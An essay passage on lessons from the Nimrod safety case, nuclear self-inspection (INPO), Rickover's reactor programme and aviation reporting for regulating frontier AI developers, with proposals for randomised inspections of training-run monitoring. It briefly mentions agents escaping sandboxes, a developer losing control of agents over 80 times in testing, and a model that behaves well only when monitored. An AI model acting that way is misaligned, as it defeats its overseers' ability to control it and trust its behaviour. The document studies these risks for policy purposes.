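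Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded that the safety case was the best opportunity to prevent the accident. In his summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he calls it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case contained many errors and missed the key dangers. He blamed this on a widespread assumption among the people involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

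That assumption made the argument circular. A safety case is supposed to test whether an aircraft is safe, but the people who wrote this one already believed it was. They therefore had little reason to search hard for hazards, and the work became an exercise in filling in forms. The result was a long document that seemed to confirm the aircraft's safety and could be shown to anyone who doubted it.

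Thirty years of flying was also weaker evidence than it seemed. If an aircraft type had a 5% chance of a catastrophic fire each year, the chance of 30 years without one would be

0.95³⁰ ≈ 21%.

The aircraft had also changed during those years. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes that a suitable assessment would have identified risks from several modifications, including one for mid-air refuelling. Flights made before a modification provide no evidence about the danger it adds. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* mentions several earlier incidents that should have alerted those responsible.

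The safety case took four years and cost more than £3 million in consultancy fees. It diverted effort from managing the aircraft's safety and gave people false confidence, so the RAF might have been better off without it. An official who checked only that a safety case existed and that an independent adviser had taken part would have been satisfied.

One crash is not enough to establish how often safety cases fail in this way. Inquiries examine the safety cases of aircraft that crash, and seldom those that led someone to fix a fuel leak in time. Haddon-Cave did not give up on the method. In a speech to Britain's nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) compared building a safety case to maintaining a motorcycle, which can be tedious or rewarding depending on the attitude of the person doing it. Regulators can require a safety case, but they have no reliable way to make people prepare it with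 the right attitude.

### Frequent harms and rare ones

In California, inspections worked against workplace injuries, which happen often. Workers in dangerous industries are injured every week, inspectors can see hazards such as an unguarded blade, and insurers count the claims. If a repair works, the employer has fewer injuries within a year or two, so managers and officials can learn from the result and researchers can measure it.

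Cary Coglianese and Thomas Menzies write in The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) that the effectiveness of rules against rare catastrophes is inherently difficult to assess, even after an accident. They describe the work of a National Academies committee that drew on academic research and case studies of two industries in four countries. The committee concluded that rules requiring companies to manage their own risks can be valuable against rare disasters, provided that the regulator can enforce them and the companies are able to carry them out.

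A rough calculation shows that AI catastrophes would be too rare for researchers to measure whether inspections prevent them. Suppose researchers compare two equal groups of companies and want to detect a 9% fall in accidents. If each group has about 1,800 accidents, chance typically changes each total by √1,800 ≈ 42, or 2.4%, and the gap between them by about 3.3%, so a 9% fall would be fairly easy to distinguish from luck. If six AI developers each had a 1-in-50 chance of a catastrophe every year, the same total of 3,600 cases would take 30,000 years to accumulate. Even if inspections halved the risk, researchers would need about 50 catastrophes at uninspected companies and 25 at inspected ones to be reasonably sure of detecting the effect.

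Regulators therefore have to rely on smaller events that might lead to a catastrophe, such as a leak, an ignored alarm or an agent that gets out of a sandbox. Reducing these events helps prevent a catastrophe if they share its causes. In OpenAI's case they did, since the monitoring gap before the attack on Hugging Face was a routine lapse.

But frequent events and rare ones can also have different causes. The oil company BP treated falling injury rates at its American refineries as a sign that they were safe. In 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. An independent panel under James Baker, a former secretary of state, later concluded that BP had wrongly relied on injury rates to judge how well it was controlling fires and explosions. Preventing slips and cuts does little to stop a tank from overflowing. Similarly, a developer could answer every alert within 30 minutes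 and still train a model that had learned to behave well only when monitored.

This limits what an AI agency could achieve through inspection alone. If half of a developer's catastrophic risk comes from routine lapses, and inspections reduce those lapses by 9%, as in California, the total risk falls by only 4.5%. The half and the 9% are both guesses, and inspectors might achieve much more at a company whose monitors are switched off. But the other half of the risk would remain even if inspectors eliminated every routine lapse.

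### What is known about AI developers

There appears to be no evidence about outcomes in frontier AI comparable to the studies of workplaces and chemical plants. No known published measurement shows that SB 53, the EU's AI Act, a company's safety framework or a system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and safeguards) has made serious incidents rarer or milder. At the start of December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for only eleven months and the AI Office's enforcement powers for four.

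A study of developers' compliance with SB 53 would answer a narrower question. Researchers could check whether each developer's framework covers the ten subjects in the act and whether the developer reported incidents on time. With access to internal records, they could also check whether the developer followed its framework. A developer could pass all three checks even if its framework were as poor as the Nimrod's safety case.

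Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 an experiment that can provide real-world evidence for federal policy. But California did not choose at random which developers the act covers, and other things also changed in 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face, the start of European enforcement and the White House accord. If developers were more careful in December than in January, nobody could say how much of the change was due to the act. Even a simple count of serious incidents would be unreliable unless California received enough information about them, which Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want the state to ensure.

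Individual cases show that a company's framework sometimes affects its conduct. OpenAI's delay of Astra is the clearest example, although OpenAI might have delayed it anyway so soon after the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause is evidence against such an effect.

System cards deserve less credit for changing safety practices. Some list flaws that UK AISI had already found through testing. The duty to publish the cards may encourage a company to arrange such tests, or to avoid any whose results would look bad.

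Comparing careful companies with careless ones would not show whether safety practices work. Levine illustrates this with a federal scheme that recognises employers for good safety management. Its members have injury rates far below the average for their industries, but an employer needs a below-average rate to join. Suppose 100 average firms adopt the scheme's methods and the methods have no effect. Some firms' injury rates will still fall by chance, and only those firms can join, so the scheme will look effective. Developers also choose whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice. If signatories have fewer incidents than developers that refuse, the reason could be that cautious companies are more likely to sign.

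An AI agency could get better evidence by selecting inspections at random, as California did. Six developers are too few to divide into groups, but between them they carry out many training runs and internal tests. The agency could inspect a random selection of these and later examine both the inspected and uninspected groups. If inspections cut the share of runs with a serious gap in monitoring from 20% to 10%, the agency would need about 200 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

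The agency would need a measure that the inspections did not distort. Workers' compensation claims served this purpose in California. Inspections would distort a count of reported incidents, as they do employers' injury logs. Officials could instead plant a harmless fake attack in each run, much as they might test an auditor, and see whether the company's staff noticed. A company might respond to an inspection of one run by improving all of them, which would be good for safety but would make the inspections look useless when inspected runs were compared with uninspected ones.

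Such a trial could show within a year or two whether inspections improve monitoring. The agency could then focus its inspections on the runs where they help most, much as Johnson and colleagues propose for workplaces. It could not use the same method to predict which run will end in a catastrophe, because that would require records of many earlier catastrophes.

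## How nuclear power and aviation became reliable, and what regulators contributed

American nuclear plants, naval reactors and airliners are the best evidence that people can learn to run dangerous technology with very few disasters. Regulators contributed to all three safety records, but much of the improvement came from things an outside agency can't easily supply, including pressure from other companies and, in the Navy, an admiral who chose his own officers.

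### How the nuclear industry inspects itself

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated wanted the industry to police its own standards of excellence as well as obey stricter federal rules. Two months later, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) describes how INPO worked in about 2010, when 26 companies ran 104 reactors at 66 sites:

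1. Every two years, a team of about 20 people inspects each site. A third of them work for INPO permanently, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other companies for that one inspection.
2. The team studies the plant's data for two weeks, then spends two weeks on site. Inspectors watch people at work, including operators in a control-room simulator, and examine maintenance, training and safety culture. INPO discourages checklists because they encourage people to tick boxes.
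3. The plant receives a report and has to answer with a plan for correcting each problem.
4. INPO grades the site from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% of sites get a 1 and most others a 2. A 5 triggers a shutdown, and INPO last gave one in the late 1980s.
5. At a conference each November, INPO's president gathers the 26 chief executives in a private room and tells them the grade of every site. Anyone whose plant got a 4 must explain it on the spot.
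6. The companies' mutual insurer sees the grades and charges well-rated plants less. A company that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would risk losing its cover.

INPO pays salaries comparable to the industry's, which few public agencies can do. Its members gave it a budget of $99 million in 2010, or nearly $1 million per reactor.

INPO's inspectors share lessons with other plants but remove the name of the site. This secrecy makes it easier for companies to be frank, but it also keeps safety information from everyone else. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) found about 12 cases in two years where the NRC, the government regulator, decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the companies privately. The NRC's inspectors could read INPO's reports at the plants, but the agency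 instructed them in its procedures not to take copies or base regulatory action on the reports.

### Did the plants become safer?

A reactor shuts down automatically, or "scrams", when its instruments detect a possible problem. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), a typical plant scrammed six times a year in the early 1980s, and by 2007 most plants did not scram at all in a given year. The NRC counted about 50 unplanned scrams among roughly 104 reactors in fiscal 2007, or about 0.5 per reactor, a fall of about 92% if INPO's "typical" plant was close to the average. The rate has probably kept falling. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, an unofficial tally, lists 464 automatic shutdowns since 2011, or about 30 a year nationwide.

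A scram is a precaution, so a lower rate is only indirect evidence of safety. But other measures also improved. INPO reports that workers' radiation exposure and industrial accidents both fell by a factor of seven. The NRC has recorded close to zero significant reactor events per year for more than 25 years. It placed 90 of 95 reactors in its highest performance category for 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

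Lyman (2009), a critic of the nuclear industry, argued that serious near misses are better evidence about safety than the absence of a large accident. His main example was the corroded reactor at Davis-Besse, whose owner belonged to INPO throughout. The Union of Concerned Scientists has criticised INPO for inspecting some plants with too little scepticism, and has questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

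It is hard to determine how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every American nuclear utility joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. The NRC also made changes after Three Mile Island, such as stationing at least two resident inspectors at each site and requiring plants to report serious events immediately. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces any safety culture in the industry to protest movements, whose members learned enough engineering to identify faults in particular plants. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, even an INPO executive gives most of the credit to the utilities' own teams.

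Safety also paid. The typical plant produced 63% of its maximum output in the early 1980s and more than 91% in 2007. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor, the extra output over a year is

0.28 × 8,760 hours × 1,000 megawatts ≈ 2.5 million megawatt-hours.

At an illustrative price of $30 per megawatt-hour, this would bring in about $74 million a year, far more than the owner's dues to INPO. Not all of that gain came from better safety, but a plant that broke down less was safer and more profitable. An AI developer may not profit in the same way from monitoring its models, because monitoring may not make a model that customers already like any more useful to them.

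### Why the companies accepted inspection

Joseph Rees, a political scientist, gave the best-known explanation in his 1994 book, *Hostages of Each Other*. An accident at the worst plant could turn the public against nuclear power and close every other plant, so each company had a strong interest in how the others behaved. INPO had no legal power, but a company that ignored its peers could expect trouble from the NRC, which did.

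At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO's pressure failed for more than two years, until an order from the NRC made it impossible to ignore. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began to report serious problems, including workers asleep on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and wrote increasingly severe letters, but the owner's response did not satisfy it. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. When the company submitted a plan for restarting, a panel that INPO had convened condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

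Jack Devanney, a blogger scornful of the NRC, credits the Price-Anderson Act instead. Under this law, an accident at one reactor can oblige the owners of all the others to help pay compensation, so the owners insure one another. His explanation fits the first half of Rees's argument well, but it doesn't explain why Peach Bottom's owner resisted until the NRC acted.

Self-policing has done badly where no regulator backed it. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began a voluntary programme in which large investment banks assessed their own risks. Bear Stearns and other banks underestimated the danger of their mortgage investments, and in 2008 the SEC's chairman ended the programme, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

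The nuclear arrangement is now under some strain. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, says that INPO is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer government inspections. He made a similar argument at a conference in March, according to the transcript, NRC's *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026). By April, only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Others may join later, and an adviser to one thought it was too early to commit.

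The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (2026) summarises a February discussion at which experts warned that recent events had challenged the NRC's independence. If Rees is right, this could weaken INPO, because the NRC would be relying on INPO while removing some of the pressure that made companies listen to it.

### Rickover's reactors

Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the US Navy's reactor programme from the late 1940s until 1982. He held posts in both the Navy and the civilian agency responsible for atomic energy, so one office designed the reactors, approved them and supervised the people who operated them.

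Rickover personally interviewed every officer who wanted to join the programme, thousands of them over his career. He could reject candidates with excellent marks because he disliked how they reasoned or handled pressure. Those he accepted spent about six months studying reactor theory and another six operating a reactor on land before they went to sea. He preferred simple designs with wide safety margins, and his representatives at the shipyards reported directly to him. He also went on the first sea trials of most new nuclear submarines, which gave him a personal interest in their condition.

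The Navy says it has never had a reactor accident in thousands of reactor-years. That record covers only reactor safety. In 1963 the nuclear-powered *Thresher* sank during a deep dive, killing 129 people, after a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. Within 54 days the Navy had set up SUBSAFE, a system to protect the hull and the equipment a crew needs to recover from flooding.

SUBSAFE divides authority among three groups. The managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can choose only designs that a separate technical authority has approved, and a safety authority checks that everyone complies. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost a submarine outside combat about once every three years. At that rate it would have lost 16 more by 2011, but it lost no submarine that SUBSAFE had certified. The *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968, lacked full certification. Newer submarines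 were also better in other ways, so SUBSAFE doesn't explain all of the improvement.

Unlike an outside agency, Rickover's office could change a design without writing a regulation and remove an officer without proving that he had broken a rule. It also knew as much as the operators did, because it had trained them. An agency that regulates a private company has to find the facts, show that the company broke a law, and then defend its order in court.

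The same concentration of power can easily go wrong. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because it both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. Rickover was probably less tempted to compromise on safety, because he had no electricity to sell and the Navy would have to operate any reactor he approved. But few people could overrule him, and in 1985 the Navy censured him for accepting gifts from a submarine builder.

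His programme did outlast him. A 1982 presidential order gave his successors eight-year terms and authority over design, training and staff selection. This is mildly encouraging for AGI safety. A safe AGI project may need an exceptional leader at the start, but an organisation can preserve some of what that leader built.

### How aviation learns from mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous instruction and descended too early. United Airlines had warned its own pilots after one of its crews nearly made the same mistake about six weeks earlier, but nobody had warned TWA's pilots.

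The FAA responded by inviting pilots and controllers to report their mistakes, but they were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA therefore took over collecting the reports in 1976, and has since received about two million. A pilot who sends NASA a report within ten days generally avoids a fine or suspension for an accidental violation, unless it involved a crime or an accident. NASA removes the names before it publishes anything.

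Airlines later added their own reporting programmes, in which representatives of the company, the union and the FAA review each report together. Airlines also collect data from ordinary flights, which can show, for example, that many pilots approach a certain runway too fast. Since the late 1990s, a team from government and industry has used this kind of data and past accidents to choose which improvements airlines should make first.

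The oil-spill commission found that American aviation had 14 or 15 major accidents a year in the 1950s, when only 20% of Americans were willing to fly. By 1991 there were four or five a year, although airlines operated ten to twenty times as many flights, so the accident rate per flight had fallen by a factor of roughly 30 to 60. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a factor of about 39.

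Confidential reporting explains only part of aviation's reliability. Jet engines also fail less often than piston engines, cockpit alarms warn pilots about high ground, and crews practise emergencies in simulators. The FAA made many of these improvements compulsory. Because it has the power to punish pilots, it could also credibly promise not to punish those who filed reports, which the airlines could not do.

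Reports help only if somebody acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people in the first major crash of an American passenger airline since 2009. Investigators found records of planes and helicopters coming too close to each other there more than 15,000 times in roughly the previous three years. The FAA had the data to recognise the danger but had not moved the helicopter route.

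### Would the same methods work for frontier AI?

Reactors, submarines and airliners became safer under conditions that frontier AI mostly lacks.

| Condition | In the older cases | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A well-understood hazard | Engineers can calculate how a reactor overheats or a wing breaks | Largely absent: there is no settled way to assess how dangerous a model is |
| Frequent small failures to learn from | Scrams, pilots' mistakes, leaks | Present: OpenAI alone admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times in testing, according to California's complaint |
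| Shared fate among companies | One meltdown stopped the industry from expanding for decades | Weak: leaders want common rules, but one company's accident has not stopped the others |
| Stable technology | A reactor or aircraft design lasts for decades | Absent: developers replace models within months |
| Decades to improve | INPO's main gains took 28 years | Doubtful, if AGI arrives as soon as many developers expect |
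| Someone able to refuse | The NRC could close a plant, and passengers could stay at home | Partial: the EU can withdraw a model from its market, but US officials have no general power to stop one |

AI developers have many small failures. These may reveal as little about the largest dangers as BP's injury rates did, but they do reveal badly isolated servers and ignored alarms, which developers could fix. A confidential reporting system for AI engineers therefore seems worth having and would probably cost little.

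The evidence from 2026 on the shared-fate condition is mixed. Leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called for industry-wide limits, and six companies signed the White House accord. Executives who thought only a careless rival would suffer from an accident would have less reason to ask for common rules.

AI companies' conduct suggests that they depend less on one another's safety than nuclear utilities did. OpenAI's competitors kept selling their models after the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic's policy on pausing still depended on how close its rivals were. A developer can gain from another's accident by winning its customers. Nuclear utilities had less opportunity to do this because most served separate regions when they founded INPO.

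This also makes it harder to copy INPO's inspections, because some of the inspectors would work for a developer's direct rivals. The oil-spill commission expected similar difficulties with trade secrets and competition law if oil companies formed their own institute, but still recommended one. Peer pressure might be weaker among six chief executives than among 26, especially if some of the six were suing or trying to overtake one another.

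A legislature could make AI developers share some of the consequences of each other's accidents. If one developer's model caused $60 billion of damage that the developer could not pay, a scheme like Price-Anderson could require all six developers to contribute $10 billion each. Each would then have a good reason to demand inspections of the others. But the largest companies could pay much more easily than a young one, and no payment could compensate for the worst catastrophes that people fear from AGI.

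Even developers who want to be more reliable may find the cost hard to accept. A commenter with many years of experience in large computing systems wrote, in response to Byrnes's essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, that after about 99.9% reliability, each improvement becomes far more expensive. Engineers also have to leave out features they can't show to be correct and make changes more slowly. Airlines and utilities could spread the expense over decades of using the same equipment. An AI developer would have to repeat the work for each new kind of model, while its competitors might not.

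### The part that no agency can order

An agency can require anything that officials can define and check. It could make a developer keep logs that nobody can alter, monitor every training run, answer alarms within a set time and give a safety officer the authority to stop work. It can also require qualified staff, as the NRC does by making each reactor operator pass an examination and hold a personal licence. A company with all of this in place would be considerably safer than OpenAI was in June 2026.

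Candour, curiosity about odd results and willingness to learn from rivals are harder for an agency to require. It can encourage them by protecting people who report mistakes, or by letting insurers reward companies that do well. It can also select for them, imperfectly, by refusing a licence to a company whose managers have a poor record.

The rest depends on leaders and staff. No rule can make an engineer voice a vague worry that might embarrass her team, or make a chief executive want to hear it. Officials can't order a technical leader to notice a danger that nobody has described. They can order a company to stop, but they can't make it look for reasons to stop before anyone else has found them.

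According to a history published by the American Nuclear Society, the NRC long believed it should regulate "power plants not people", because intrusive oversight of management might destroy a company's sense that safety was its own responsibility. Three Mile Island and later mishaps changed its view. The agency paid social scientists to measure how much organisational problems added to the risk of an accident, and put behavioural experts on its inspection teams. Its relationship with the industry became highly adversarial. In 2011 the NRC published a policy statement on the safety culture it expects, but did not make it a binding rule.

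Measurements of safety culture can be hard to interpret. In March 2010, reviewers surveyed the crew of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig at the request of its owner, Transocean. They judged the rig "relatively strong" in many core aspects of safety management, although 46% of the crew thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The rig exploded five weeks later. An official who read the whole survey in March might reasonably have visited a different rig first, even though the 46% looks like a warning in hindsight.

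BP, which was in charge of the well, had also been improving by some measures. After the Texas City explosion, it agreed to have an independent expert monitor its refineries. He found that BP had met nearly all its 2009 milestones on time but still had much work to do. His job did not include drilling, and the care BP was learning to take in its refineries evidently had not reached the people making decisions about the Deepwater Horizon's well.

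### Alternatives to ordinary regulation

Some people conclude that if agencies cannot make several competing companies careful enough, governments should change who builds AGI or whether anyone does.

If fewer companies were developing AGI, they would face less pressure to race, and officials could examine each one more closely. Suppose each of six developers has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%. With two developers, it is about 4%. Each of the two would have to become nearly three times as dangerous, at 5.9% a year, to bring the total back to 11%. The main objection is that two companies would control an extremely powerful technology. A government that depended on them might also be unable to refuse them anything, and it would have fewer companies to compare their conduct against.

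**Licensing companies and their leaders.** Licensing would require a company to show that it was competent before it trained a frontier model, so officials would not need to prove that a particular model was dangerous. British regulators already vet banks' senior managers. However, officials may be poor judges of character and skill. In 2010 Britain's financial regulator interviewed Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with little banking experience, and approved him as chairman of the Co-operative Bank. The bank came close to collapse in 2013, and Flowers told a parliamentary committee that it had assets of £3 billion when the true figure was about £47 billion. Britain has since tightened its rules, but an AI agency would judge people in a younger field, where experts still disagree about what competence means. A government could also refuse a licence to a leader it disliked.

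**A government-run project** would come closest to Rickover's programme. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act, read literally, might let the president take over so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, though lawyers dispute whether this would work in practice. A government could also protect the model from foreign spies better than a company could. In her design, the people who monitor the risks would work separately from those who manage them.

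The main objection is that the government would judge its own work, probably in secret and while racing other countries. The Soviet Navy also ran and supervised its own reactors, and sailors died in reactor accidents aboard the submarines K-19 in 1961 and K-27 in 1968. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a project should exist, but warns that a careless one could damage national security more than the present arrangement does.

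A ban on training more powerful models would give researchers time to understand the hazard, and developers time to build the habits that took the nuclear industry decades to form. Apart from the drawbacks of delay, the main objection is that developers elsewhere could continue if only the United States stopped. An international halt would solve this problem only if each government could detect secret training by the others. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a project to develop technology for verifying compliance, including controls built into AI chips. Until such technology exists and governments trust it, each country would have reason to suspect the others of cheating, and to cheat as well.
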